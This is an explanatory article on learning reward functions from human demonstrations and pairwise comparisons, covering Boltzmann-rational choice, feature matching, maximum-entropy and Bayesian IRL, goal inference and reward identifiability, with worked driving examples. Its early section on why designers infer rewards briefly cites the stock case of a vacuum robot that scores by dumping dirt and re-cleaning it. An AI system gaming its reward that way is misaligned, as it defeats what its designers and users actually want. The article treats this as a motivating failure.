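# Inferring human intentions and preferences from demonstrations and pairwise comparisons in active learning

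## Reward functions and the two kinds of evidence people give

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning and robotics that aims to let a machine work out what a person wants from evidence the person supplies. The machine learns a reward function, a rule that gives behaviour a higher numerical score the more the person wants it. The machine can then plan its behaviour, or train by trial and error, to score well.

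The field relies mainly on two kinds of evidence, demonstrations and pairwise comparisons. In a demonstration, the person produces the behaviour, for example by driving a car or guiding a robot's arm through a motion. In a pairwise comparison, the person watches two behaviours and picks the better one. People make mistakes at both, so the methods treat both as noisy evidence about a reward function that nobody observes directly. In active learning, the machine also chooses which evidence to request, usually by deciding which two behaviours to show next.

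### Why designers infer rewards

An engineer could instead write the reward function by hand, which is easy enough for chess but harder for driving. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) uses driving as an example of a task where people want several things at once and struggle to specify the trade-off. Most drivers want to arrive soon and also keep their distance from other cars, but hardly any could say how many seconds of delay an extra metre of distance is worth.

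A small error in the formula can also produce behaviour that is very wrong. In a stock example, a vacuum robot that is rewarded each time it cleans up dirt scores best by repeatedly dumping the dirt and cleaning it up again. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) addresses this kind of failure by treating the engineer's formula as evidence about the true objective rather than as the objective itself, interpreted in light of the environments the engineer had in mind when writing it.

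Another approach, behavioural cloning, skips the reward and copies the person's actions directly. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) contrasts the two approaches using the example of an expert who drives across a city as fast as possible. A learner that copies the expert learns to turn right at a particular junction, but has no example to copy at a junction the expert never visited. A learner that infers a reward might find that the expert favours roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs, which also applies to streets the expert never drove. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) traces the general point to the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who argued that a small change in the environment can make copied behaviour useless while the reward behind it stays the same.

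Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, warn that a robot with a wrong model of the person may infer a worse reward function than a designer could have written by hand. For safety-critical machines such as cars, they think designers may need to set some constraints in advance that the machine can't change based on what it learns from its user.

### Trajectories, features and weights

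The methods need a precise description of behaviour. At each moment the world is in some state, such as the positions and speeds of all the cars on a stretch of road, and the machine takes an action. The dynamics are the rules by which actions change the situation. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, write them as a function f that turns the current state and action into the next state:

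s(t+1) = f(s(t), a(t))

A trajectory, written ξ, is the whole sequence of states and actions from start to finish. The dynamics f are deterministic here, so the starting state and the actions determine every later state. (In other versions, the next state can be partly random.) A trajectory is feasible if some sequence of actions would produce it under the dynamics.

Nobody can score every possible trajectory separately, so the designer first boils each one down to a few measured properties, its features. For a car these might be speed and distance from other traffic. Adding up each feature over the trajectory gives a short list of numbers, Φ(ξ). The weights w record how much the person cares about each feature, and the reward is the weighted sum:

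R(ξ) = w · Φ(ξ) = w₁Φ₁(ξ) + w₂Φ₂(ξ) + …

Given the features, learning what the person wants means learning the weights w. This greatly simplifies the problem, but it works only if the designer picked the right features. If no feature measures how smooth the ride is, no setting of the weights can represent a preference for smooth rides.

The linear form is less restrictive than it looks, because a feature can be any function of the trajectory. If closeness becomes alarming only at the last moment, a designer can use a feature that rises steeply as two cars converge. But linear rewards still cause trouble in some tasks. Bıyık (2022), in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, describes a mini-golf study in which people gave eight targets distinct scores from 2 to 9 and a robot tried to learn their preferences from comparisons of its shots. The shots that maximise a linear reward always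 lie near the corners of the region the robot can hit, so the linear learner kept exploring the edges and missed good targets in the middle. After 15 queries, a Gaussian process (a flexible model with no fixed formula) predicted people's preferences significantly better. Most of the work on active comparisons for robots still uses linear rewards because a handful of weights is manageable, whereas tracking uncertainty over a large number of parameters is hard, as Bıyık acknowledges.

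That uncertainty has a name. The learner's belief, b(w), is its probability distribution over possible reward functions, which for linear rewards means over possible weights. It starts as a prior, often one that treats all weights alike, and each piece of evidence updates it by Bayes' rule:

new b(w) ∝ old b(w) × P(evidence | w)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so after multiplying, the learner rescales the results to make the probabilities add up to 1. Weights under which the evidence was likely gain probability, and the others lose it. How much each probability changes depends on the last factor, the probability that a person with weights w would have produced this demonstration or given this answer.

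### Feedback as a noisy choice

For years, researchers mostly built separate methods for learning from demonstrations and from answers to questions. Jeon and colleagues argue that in both cases the person chooses an option from a set, and chooses roughly the one with the highest reward. In a comparison, the set contains the two trajectories shown, while in a demonstration it contains every trajectory the person could have produced. Nobody lists that second set for the person, which is why the paper's title includes the word "implicit".

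The same reading extends to behaviour that does not look like feedback. Someone who hits a robot's off switch could have left it alone, and each option leads to a trajectory. If the person presses the switch, the robot freezes where it is for the rest of the time, and otherwise it carries on as planned. The press therefore amounts to a comparison, from which the robot can conclude that its plan scored worse than standing still. The engineer's handwritten formula can also be read as a choice among all the formulas the engineer might have written. Demonstrations and comparisons fit this scheme easily, but Jeon and colleagues had to adjust some earlier methods to make them fit, including those for off-switch presses and for praise and punishment, and they do not expect the scheme to cover every type of feedback.

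"Roughly the highest reward" needs a number attached. The standard choice is the Boltzmann-rational model, in which people choose an option with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward. For an option c from a set C:

P(c | w, C) = exp(β R(c)) / Σ exp(β R(c′))

The sum in the denominator runs over every option c′ in C, including c itself. The number β, which is never negative, is the rationality coefficient, and it sets how reliably people choose the better option. With only two options the formula depends on nothing but the difference between their rewards:

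P(ξ₁ over ξ₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β [R(ξ₁) − R(ξ₂)]))

If one trajectory has 1 more unit of reward than the other, a person with β = 0 chooses between them at random. At β = 1 the person picks the better trajectory about 73% of the time, and at β = 5 more than 99% of the time. If the difference is only 0.1, a person with β = 1 picks the better trajectory just 52% of the time. Mistakes are common when the options are nearly equal and rare when one is much better, which matches at least the general pattern of human error.

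Doubling every weight has the same effect on the formula as doubling β, so a careful person with mild preferences is indistinguishable from a careless person with strong ones. Bıyık and colleagues therefore restrict w to a length of at most 1. They also give demonstrations a separate rationality coefficient. This makes sense because steering a robot arm with many joints is much harder than saying which of two motions looks better.

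Psychologists and economists had used the exponential form for decades, and Jeon and colleagues add a derivation. They consider a person who settles for "good enough", whose choices on average fall short of the best available reward by some fixed amount. Of all the probability distributions that fit this description, the Boltzmann distribution has the greatest entropy, meaning that it adds the fewest assumptions. The larger the shortfall, the smaller β. This is a good reason to use the model as a default when one knows little else about how people err, but it isn't evidence that they err this way, and experiments give reasons to doubt it.

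As β grows without limit, the noise disappears and each choice becomes a hard constraint that the chosen option has at least as much reward as every alternative. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this limit with a small grid world in which a robot walks to a goal near a rug. The reward has three features: being on the rug, getting it dirty and reaching the goal. Suppose a person compares two routes to the goal and prefers the one that avoids the rug to the one that crosses it. This rules out the half of the weight space in which walking on the rug is good, but gives no information about the goal, since both routes end there. Demonstrating a route around the rug to the goal rules out the same weights. It also rules out those under which reaching the goal is bad, because the person could have gone elsewhere, and those under which a dirty rug is good, because the person could have touched its edge.

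A demonstration's extra information comes from the options the person passed over, and the learner has to guess what those were. Jeon and colleagues warn that nobody observes this implicit set, and a designer who gets it wrong may get the reward wrong too. If a person's hands are too unsteady to trace a smooth path, but the learner counts smooth paths among the options, it will mistake the wobble for a preference. Comparisons avoid this problem because both options are visible, but each comparison yields at most one bit of information.

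### Passive and active evidence

Bıyık and colleagues call demonstrations passive evidence. The robot lets the person show what they want without interfering, so it learns about whatever situations happen to come up. In their example, a car learns to merge from a few demonstrations, each in front of an ordinary driver, and causes an accident when it merges the same way in front of an aggressive one. People cannot demonstrate every situation in advance, and their demonstrations may not show what they want. Bıyık and colleagues cite work suggesting that people want an autonomous car to drive more timidly than they drive themselves.

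Comparisons can be active, meaning that the learner builds each question around what its current belief leaves uncertain. *A Generalized Acquisition Function* (2024) describes the purpose as directing human effort to the parts of the reward that the evidence so far leaves open. Each answer gives at most one bit, so the choice of question matters a lot. If a car has established only that its passenger wants to merge at somewhere between 20 and 30 mph, asking "24.9 or 25.1?" would efficiently halve the range if the passenger could feel the difference. But as Bıyık and colleagues remark, the two options seem the same to a person, so the answer provides almost no information. A good acquisition rule, the formula for scoring possible questions, therefore has to account for the person's likely errors.

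The field began with demonstrations and later moved to active questions. Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments*, introduced inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the problem of inferring a reward function from demonstrations, partly to model how humans and animals behave. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, gave algorithms for it and encountered its main difficulty, that a large set of reward functions fits the same behaviour. Abbeel and Ng (2004) showed that a machine could come close to the expert's performance without recovering the expert's reward. Lima and colleagues (2006) replaced the demonstrations with an evaluator who judges behaviours relative to one another. Rachel Holladay and colleagues (2016) proposed that a robot should choose its comparisons actively, using the Boltzmann-rational model. Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues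 (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, used a car as their test case and had the machine generate both trajectories from scratch, in continuous motion and among other moving agents. The machine chose the pair expected to remove the most volume from the space of candidate rewards.

### A driving example

We can follow the calculations by hand in a much smaller car problem. Each trajectory has two features, speed and the gap to other cars, both in arbitrary units. The three feasible trajectories are A = (2, 0), which is fast and follows closely; B = (0, 2), which is slow and stays well back; and Mid = (1.2, 1.2), which is a compromise. The passenger is one of three types: hurried, with weights (1, 0); balanced, with weights (0.7, 0.7); or cautious, with weights (0, 1). All three weight vectors have a length of about 1, so no type counts as having stronger preferences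 than another. To get a trajectory's reward, we multiply each feature by its weight and add the results.

| Trajectory (speed, gap) | Hurried (1, 0) | Balanced (0.7, 0.7) | Cautious (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (2, 0) | 2 | 1.4 | 0 |
| B (0, 2) | 0 | 1.4 | 2 |
| Mid (1.2, 1.2) | 1.2 | 1.68 | 1.2 |

The hurried passenger likes A best, and the cautious passenger likes B best. The balanced passenger has no preference between A and B but likes Mid best, by only 0.28, because it offers slightly more than half of each extreme. If Mid were at (1, 1), it would tie with A and B for this passenger.

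The car assigns each passenger type a prior probability of one third. The rationality coefficient is 1, so all three types will fairly often choose something other than their favourite. If the passenger takes the wheel, the demonstration is a choice among all three trajectories. If the car asks instead, it has three possible questions: A or B, A or Mid, and B or Mid.

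## Inferring a reward from demonstrations

Suppose the passenger takes the wheel and drives Mid. To update its belief, the car needs the probability that each type of passenger would do this. For a hurried passenger, the exponentials of the three rewards are 7.39 for A, 1 for B and 3.32 for Mid, so the probability of Mid is 3.32 / 11.71, or about 0.28. A cautious passenger has the same rewards with A and B swapped, which again gives 0.28. For a balanced passenger, the probability is 5.37 / 13.48, or about 0.40. The prior is equal for all three types, so the car just rescales these three probabilities to add up to 1. The table shows the resulting belief, and what it would have been if the passenger had driven A.

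| Passenger | Prior | Probability of driving Mid | Belief after Mid | Probability of driving A | Belief after A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurried | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Balanced | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Cautious | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.09 | 0.08 |

Driving Mid slightly favours the balanced type but doesn't help distinguish the hurried type from the cautious one. The evidence is weak because a balanced passenger prefers Mid by only 0.28, and at β = 1 that difference hardly affects what people do. At β = 5 the same demonstration would raise the probability of the balanced type to 0.95, since a reliable hurried passenger would almost always choose A.

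The calculation was easy because the example has only three trajectories and three reward functions. For a real car, there are too many of both to list, and the main IRL methods differ in how they handle this. All of them need a model of the dynamics, because the learner has to work out what else the person could have done.

| | Feature matching | Maximum-entropy IRL | Bayesian IRL |
|---|---|---|---|
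| Input | Demonstrations, features, dynamics | Demonstrations, features, dynamics | Demonstrations, dynamics, a prior over rewards, a rationality coefficient |
| Objective | Behave so that average features equal the demonstrator's | Find the weights that make the demonstrations most probable | Compute the belief over rewards |
| Inner planning step | Find the best behaviour for each trial set of weights | Find how often a noisy planner would visit each state | Find the value of every action under each sampled reward |
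| Output | Behaviour about as good as the demonstrator's | One set of weights and a probability for every trajectory | Samples from the belief |

### Feature matching

Abbeel and Ng start from the fact that when reward is a linear function of features, two drivers with the same average features earn the same average reward, whatever the weights are. A learner that matches the demonstrator's average features therefore performs as well as the demonstrator, even if it never finds out what the demonstrator wanted. If the two feature averages are at most ε apart and the true weights have length at most 1, the average rewards differ by at most ε.

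The learner first averages the features over the recorded demonstrations. It then builds up a collection of policies, a policy being a rule for what to do in each state:

1. Start with any policy and compute its average features.
2. Find the weights under which the demonstrator beats every policy in the collection by the largest margin.
3. If that margin is at most ε, stop.
4. Otherwise, use reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights, add it to the collection and return to step 2.

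Abbeel and Ng also give a simpler version of step 2. The learner keeps one running mixture of its policies. Each time it finds a new policy, it blends that policy into the mixture in whatever proportion brings the average features closest to the demonstrator's, and uses the remaining difference as the new weights. (To follow a mixture, it picks one of the policies at random at the start of each drive.)

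In the driving example, the target is Mid's features, (1.2, 1.2). Suppose the car starts with A, at (2, 0). The target minus A is (−0.8, 1.2), and B is the best trajectory when those numbers are used as weights. The car can now mix A and B equally, for average features of (1, 1), which leaves a difference of (0.2, 0.2). Under these weights A and B each score 0.4 and Mid scores 0.48, so the car adds Mid, matches the target exactly and stops.

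The final weights are balanced, but this is weak evidence about the passenger's preferences, because Mid is the best trajectory for any positive weights where the smaller is at least two-thirds of the larger. This kind of ambiguity limits how well a learned reward transfers to new situations. Abbeel and Ng guarantee only performance. The number of demonstrations sufficient for that guarantee grows with 1/ε², where ε is the permitted error, so halving the error requires four times as many demonstrations.

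Abbeel and Ng tested the method in a simulated grid of 128 by 128 cells, where 30% of moves did not go as intended and only a few regions carried a reward. The method came close to the expert's performance with a few demonstrations, far fewer than a learner that copied the expert's actions needed. They also built a highway simulator in which one of them drove for two minutes in each of five styles, from avoiding collisions to hitting as many cars as possible. Judged by eye, the learner reproduced all five. It gave collisions a negative weight after the careful demonstration and a positive one after the reckless one. But nobody had specified a true reward for any of these styles, so the results could not be scored against one, and a person chose the final policy by inspecting the candidates.

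When demonstrators are imperfect, feature matching may not determine which mixture of policies to choose. If someone sometimes drives badly, the learner may have to mix good and bad policies to match the driver's average feature values, and many different mixtures will match them equally well.

### Maximum-entropy IRL

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, resolve this ambiguity. Of all the probability distributions over trajectories that match the demonstrator's average features, they choose the one with the greatest entropy, which adds no preference that the features don't require. When the dynamics are deterministic, it has this form:

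P(ξ | w) = exp(w · Φ(ξ)) / Z(w)

Z(w) = Σ exp(w · Φ(ξ′)), summed over every feasible trajectory ξ′

This is the Boltzmann-rational model again, with every feasible trajectory as an option and the rationality coefficient absorbed into the weights.

The learner looks for the weights that make the demonstrations most probable. For one demonstration ξ, the log-likelihood is

log P(ξ | w) = w · Φ(ξ) − log Z(w)

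Differentiating the first term gives the demonstrator's features. Differentiating log Z(w) gives the average features of all trajectories, each weighted by its probability under the current weights. So the gradient is

gradient = Φ(ξ) − Σ P(ξ′ | w) Φ(ξ′)

or the demonstrator's features minus the features the model expects. With several demonstrations, the learner uses their average for the first term. If the demonstrator kept a larger gap than the model expects, the learner raises the weight on the gap, and it keeps adjusting until the two sides agree. With deterministic dynamics the log-likelihood has no false peaks for the search to get stuck on. When the dynamics are partly random, Ziebart and colleagues use an approximation that assumes the randomness has little effect on behaviour.

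Suppose the car's current guess is the hurried passenger's weights, (1, 0). It then expects average features of about (1.60, 0.51), but the passenger who drove Mid produced (1.2, 1.2). The gradient is (−0.40, 0.69), so the car should put less weight on speed and more on the gap.

But if the car keeps following the gradient, the weights grow without limit. In this example, the average features are exactly (1.2, 1.2) only if the car drives Mid every time, and the model gives Mid a probability of 1 only when the weights are infinitely large. The maximum likelihood estimate therefore describes a passenger who has balanced preferences and never makes mistakes, even though one demonstration is only weak evidence for balance. Limiting the size of the weights prevents this, and Ziebart and colleagues use an optimisation method that has a similar effect. The output is still a single best guess, with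 no measure of its uncertainty.

They applied the method to GPS records of more than 100,000 miles driven by 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. They represented the roads as over 300,000 segments joined by 900,000 transitions, and described each route by 22 features, such as miles on each type of road and the number of hard left turns. After training on a fifth of the usable trips, the model predicted the routes of the rest from their starting points and destinations. Its most likely route covered 78.8% of the distance the driver travelled. The fastest route covered 72.4%, and the route predicted by the best competing IRL method covered 77.7%. Both differences are statistically significant, but the second is only about one percentage point.

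### The sum over all trajectories

The difficult part of the maximum-entropy formula is computing Z(w). In Abbeel and Ng's highway simulator, the car has five possible actions, and a two-minute drive contains 1,200 time steps. If the driver can choose a new action at every step, there are 5¹²⁰⁰ possible action sequences, or roughly 10⁸³⁹. The learner must also recompute Z(w) every time it changes the weights.

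Ziebart and colleagues avoid listing every trajectory by exploiting the states that trajectories share. Their algorithm works backwards from the end of the journey. For each state, it sums the exponentiated rewards of all the ways to continue from there, using the sums already computed for the states one step later. The probability of taking an action is its share of the state's total. The algorithm then works forwards from the starting point to find how often the model visits each state, which gives the expected features. Each sweep over the Pittsburgh road network involves 900,000 transitions, far fewer than the number of possible routes.

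This works as long as the learner can list the states. For a robot arm with seven joints, dividing each joint's range into just 100 positions gives 10¹⁴ states, before counting speeds or nearby objects. Deep versions of IRL, which replace the weighted sum of features with a neural network, usually target problems of this size, so they estimate Z from a sample of trajectories.

To do this, the learner draws trajectories from some distribution q, computes exp(R(ξ)) / q(ξ) for each one and averages the results. The average is correct in expectation for any q that covers all the trajectories, but a poor choice of q makes it very noisy. For the hurried passenger, the true sum is 11.7. If the car samples A, B and Mid with equal probability, a single draw gives an estimate of 22.2, 3 or 10. If it samples them with their Boltzmann probabilities, every draw gives exactly 11.7. The Boltzmann distribution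 is therefore the best choice of q, but it is also the distribution the learner is trying to compute.

In guided cost learning, which Chelsea Finn, Sergey Levine and Pieter Abbeel introduced in 2016, the learner alternates between using trajectories from its current policy to improve the reward and using the reward to improve the policy. Each improvement to the policy makes the next trajectories more useful. The learner no longer has to finish planning before each change to the reward.

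Adversarial versions avoid calculating Z by training a classifier to tell the person's trajectories from the policy's, while the policy learns to produce trajectories that the classifier labels as the person's. This resembles Abbeel and Ng's loop. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* describes step 2 of that loop as training a classifier to distinguish the expert from every policy found so far, and step 4 as searching for a policy that the classifier labels as the expert.

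To get a reward out of this, researchers give the classifier a particular form. It estimates the probability that a trajectory came from the person as

exp(f(ξ)) / [exp(f(ξ)) + q(ξ)]

where q(ξ) is the policy's probability of producing the trajectory and f is a neural network. Given equal numbers of trajectories from both sources, a perfect classifier would have exp(f(ξ)) equal to the person's own probability of producing ξ. Under the maximum-entropy model, that makes f(ξ) = R(ξ) − log Z. The network learns the reward with the constant already subtracted, and a constant doesn't change which trajectory is best. Justin Fu, Katie Luo and Levine (2017) built a practical method by applying this form to single steps. By contrast, the better-known method of Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon (2016) uses an ordinary classifier. If the policy succeeds in imitating the person, that classifier can only guess,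 so the method outputs a policy and no usable reward.

### Bayesian IRL

An active learner needs to know what it is still unsure about, so a single best reward isn't enough. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compute a belief over rewards instead. They break each demonstration into pairs of a state and the action the person took there. For each pair, the likelihood is

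P(a | s, R) ∝ exp(α Q*(s, a, R))

Here Q* is the total reward the person would collect by taking action a now and acting optimally afterwards, and α is a rationality coefficient. The belief is proportional to the product of these likelihoods and the prior. Normalising each likelihood requires summing only over the actions available in one state, not over whole trajectories.

The prior can include knowledge about the task. If most states probably have almost no reward, a designer can use a prior that peaks at zero. For a task with a few goal states, Ramachandran and Amir suggest a prior that favours rewards near either end of the range.

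The belief usually can't be written as a formula, so their algorithm, PolicyWalk, draws samples from it. It starts at a random reward function and proposes a small change to it at each step. If the proposed reward function is more probable given the demonstrations, the algorithm moves there. If it is half as probable, the algorithm moves there half the time and otherwise stays put. This rule uses only the ratio of the two probabilities, so the unknown constant cancels out. Over many steps, the algorithm visits each reward function in proportion to its probability.

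Each step also requires planning, because Q* depends on optimal behaviour under the proposed reward. PolicyWalk saves time by keeping the best policy from the previous step. A small change in reward often leaves that policy optimal, and when it doesn't, a few rounds of improvement usually make it optimal again.

The learner can choose its own behaviour by planning for the average reward function in its belief. Ramachandran and Amir prove that this minimises the expected loss from not knowing the true reward. Under the prior, the car's average weights are about (0.57, 0.57), and Mid is the best trajectory. After the passenger drives Mid, the average is about (0.58, 0.58), so the car still chooses Mid. If the passenger had driven A instead, the average would be about (0.83, 0.29), and the car would switch to A.

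Ramachandran and Amir compared their Bayesian method with Ng and Russell's earlier algorithm in simulations with 10 to 1,000 states. They used two deliberately imperfect demonstrators, one that had stopped learning before reaching the best policy and one that planned only a limited number of steps ahead. The Bayesian method recovered the rewards more accurately and produced better policies. Both demonstrators were still simulated agents that tried to maximise a reward, so the experiment provides no evidence about people with systematic biases.

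Ziebart and colleagues object to modelling each action separately. In their example, three equally good routes lead from one place to another, so each should have a probability of one third. But two of the routes share their first stretch of road. In the action-level model, a driver first chooses between two roads, with a 50% chance of each, and those on the shared road later choose between its two routes. The separate route ends up with 50% and the others with 25% each. A learner using this model could mistake the layout of the roads for a preference. The practical difference was small on the taxi data, where the action-level model's most likely routes matched 77.3% of the distance travelled, compared with 78.8% for maximum entropy.

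The opening calculation combined the two ideas by keeping a belief over rewards, as in Bayesian IRL, and scoring whole trajectories, as in maximum-entropy IRL. Bıyık and colleagues do the same for robots. Choi and Kim show in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that most earlier IRL algorithms amount to finding the single most probable reward under some choice of prior and likelihood.

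A full belief about the reward has uses beyond choosing questions. Brown (2020), in *Safe and Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, uses one to calculate high-confidence limits on how much worse a policy might perform than the best one under the unknown true reward. Brown found that this needed few demonstrations but too much computation for complex tasks. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reduces the computation by sampling the values of actions and calculating rewards from them, which is much easier than calculating values from rewards. Its sampler scales better than PolicyWalk and also handles continuous states.

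### Inferring goals

Often the learner only needs to know where someone is going. A goal is a simple kind of reward function, under which every step costs a little until the person arrives. Inferring the goal is then the same calculation as before, with a list of goals in place of a list of weights:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

Ziebart and colleagues used this to predict taxi destinations from the first part of a trip. A driver heading west is taking a very inefficient route to anywhere in the east, so eastern destinations become less likely. If the drive so far has reduced the best achievable total reward by 3 units for one destination and not at all for another, the odds shift towards the second by a factor of about e³, or 20. When two destinations both lie to the west, their relative probability depends mostly on the prior.

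Psychologists call this inverse planning and use it to explain how people understand each other. Infants between six and twelve months old expect a moving shape to take an efficient path to its goal, even after the obstacles change. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) tested whether the formula predicts adults' judgements in detail.

In Baker and colleagues' first experiment, 16 people watched short animations of an "alien" moving through a grid towards one of three marked goals. A wall stood in the way, sometimes with a gap in it. The animation paused partway, and the participants rated how likely each goal was. The researchers compared the average ratings for 99 clips with the predictions of three inverse-planning models, all based on noisy, Boltzmann-style planning. In the first model the alien had a single fixed goal, in the second it could switch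 goals, and in the third it could visit a subgoal on the way. They also tested a simple heuristic that infers the goal only from the direction of the latest move.

In the second experiment, another 16 people saw a longer path and judged what the alien had in mind at an earlier point. In the third, 23 people saw complete paths and predicted how the same alien would travel from a new starting place. The table gives the correlations between the models' predictions and people's ratings, where 1 is a perfect match.

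| Model | Judging the current goal | Judging an earlier goal | Predicting a new path |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Goal can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Possible subgoal | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Latest move only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The simple heuristic does nearly as well as the best model in the first experiment because most paths point fairly directly at their goal. The clearest evidence for inverse planning comes from the clips where their predictions differ. When an alien walked around the wall despite a gap that offered a shortcut to goal B, people rated goal A nearly twice as likely as B, even while its latest moves fitted both goals equally well, because they took into account the shortcut it hadn't used. The heuristic gave the two goals almost equal ratings.

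The fit is impressive, but no single model did best in all three experiments, and Baker and colleagues fitted the noise level and other settings separately for each one. People seem to reason as if others plan efficiently, while their assumptions about what kinds of goals others have depend on the task. The experiments also measured how closely the models agreed with human observers, whose judgements could be wrong. The researchers drew the alien's paths themselves, so there was no true goal to check those judgements against.

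*A computational framework for understanding embodied plans* (Shah, Saeed and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach from dots in a grid to people moving blocks by hand. Its model, GenEA, plans with a simulated body and a physics engine. It gives each plan a probability proportional to the exponential of minus the energy of its movements. The physics matters because an efficient plan may use gravity, for instance by pulling out one block so that those above it drop into place.

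Sixty people each judged 36 trials. In some, they saw a hand reaching for certain blocks and rated which of two finished structures the person was trying to build. In others, they saw the finished structure and rated which of two first actions led to it. GenEA's preferences correlated with theirs at 0.88, significantly higher than the correlations for a version without physics, simple distance-based rules or ChatGPT 5.0. That figure pools both kinds of trial, so it doesn't separately measure how well GenEA infers goals. GenEA receives an exact description of the blocks, whereas a robot would have to get this from its cameras.

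These experiments give the observer two or three possible goals, but outside the laboratory the observer has no such list. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) lets a robot describe a person's intent as a short Python program, which can include subgoals, a required order of steps and constraints on where things go. The robot scores each candidate program by how well a noisy planner following it would explain the demonstration. *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026) accounts for physical effort and the value of the goal, and adds penalties that depend on how two people are related. This model came closest to people's judgements, and it can also infer two people's relationship from their actions.

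## When a learned reward generalises and which demonstrations help

The main reason to infer a reward instead of copying actions is that the reward should carry over to new situations, including those with different dynamics. On an icy road, a car that brakes at the usual point slides into the junction, but a learner that has inferred the goal of stopping before the line can plan to brake earlier.

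This argument assumes that the person's reward is the same in both environments, which is often reasonable. It also assumes that the learner has found that reward rather than another that produces the same behaviour in the environment where the person gave the demonstrations. The second assumption can fail badly, and collecting more demonstrations in the same environment doesn't help.

A reward function is identifiable from some kind of evidence if an unlimited amount of that evidence would single it out. The passenger's reward in the car example is identifiable from demonstrations. If the passenger drove many times, the car could measure how often they chose A, B and Mid. If the rationality coefficient is known, those frequencies would determine both weights. The car had only two weights to learn, but when a learner allows a separate reward for every action in every state, some reward functions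 predict the same behaviour, and no number of demonstrations can distinguish them.

### Potential shaping

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell analysed the main source of this ambiguity, potential shaping, in 1999. Give every state s a number Φ(s), its potential. Then, for each move from a state s to the next state s′, add the change in potential to the reward:

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

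(With discounting, the discount factor multiplies Φ(s′). If the next state is random, Φ(s′) is averaged over the possible next states.) Over a whole trajectory, the added terms cancel except for the potentials at the start and end. If every trajectory starts in the same state and ends at the same potential, shaping adds the same amount to all of them, so it can't change which one is best.

Suppose a person at a starting point can go left to a place L, where the true reward is 1, or right to a place R, where it is 0. The episode then ends. Now suppose we shape this reward with a potential of 2 at L and 0 everywhere else. Going left raises the potential by 2, so that action now has a reward of 2. Leaving L lowers the potential by 2, so the reward at L falls from 1 to −1.

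| | True reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Going left | 0 | 2 |
| Being at L | 1 | −1 |
| Going right | 0 | 0 |
| Being at R | 0 | 0 |
| Total for left, which leads to L | 1 | 1 |
| Total for right, which leads to R | 0 | 0 |
| Total for left after a swap, when it leads to R | 0 | 2 |
| Total for right after a swap, when it leads to L | 1 | −1 |

In the original environment, both rewards give the same totals. With β = 1, both predict that the person goes left 73% of the time, so we can't tell which reward is the true one, even from the person's mistakes.

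If the two actions swap destinations, the best choice under the true reward is to go right and collect 1 at L. A learner that plans with the shaped reward still goes left, expecting 2, and ends up at R with a true reward of 0. It has inferred a reward and planned correctly with the new dynamics, but it makes the same mistake as a learner that copied the person.

A learner that inferred the shaped reward from behaviour cannot separate the shaping terms from the rest of the reward, so it cannot recalculate them for the new dynamics. If it could, going right would get the bonus of 2 instead, and the shaping would be harmless.

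Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, write out how much ambiguity this leaves, using a result from Haoyang Cao, Samuel Cohen and Lukasz Szpruch. If a demonstrator follows the maximum-entropy model and visits every state, all the rewards that explain the demonstrator's policy π have the form

r(s, a) = V(s) − γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′) + λ log π(a | s)

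Here p gives the dynamics, γ is the discount factor, λ is the amount of noise in the person's choices, and the sum runs over the possible next states. V can be any function of the state, so one number per state remains free. In a world with 20 states and five actions, the reward consists of 100 numbers, and unlimited demonstrations leave 20 of them undetermined. Setting V to zero gives λ log π(a | s), a reward that fits the demonstrations and favours the actions the demonstrator usually takes.

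A perfect demonstrator leaves even more ambiguity. Someone who always takes the best action shows that the alternatives are no better, but not how much worse they are. Occasional mistakes provide that information if the learner knows how noisy the person is.

A designer can reduce the ambiguity by restricting the features. If the only features in the example were arriving at L and arriving at R, no weights could give a reward of 2 to going left. Lazzati and Metelli report that Fu, Luo and Levine added assumptions for this purpose after seeing that the reward log π(a | s) could fail in new environments. But such an assumption has to be true of the person, and some drivers do dislike turning across traffic, wherever the turn leads.

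### Demonstrations under different dynamics

The set of rewards that fit a person's behaviour depends on the dynamics p, so two environments with different dynamics give different sets. Only rewards in both sets can explain the person's behaviour in both environments.

In the left-right example, let a be the extra reward for going left rather than right, and b the extra reward for being at L rather than R. In the original environment, the person's choices depend only on a + b, and the learner can infer from their frequencies that a + b = 1. After the swap, going right leads to L, so the choices depend on b − a, which is also 1. The two equations give a = 0 and b = 1, so the person has no preference for either action and prefers L to R. The shaped reward has a = 2 and b = −1. Under it, the person would go left 95% of the time after the swap, but they actually go right 73% of the time.

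One ambiguity remains, because adding the same constant to the rewards at L and R changes no choice in either environment. This ambiguity is harmless, at least when all trajectories have the same length.

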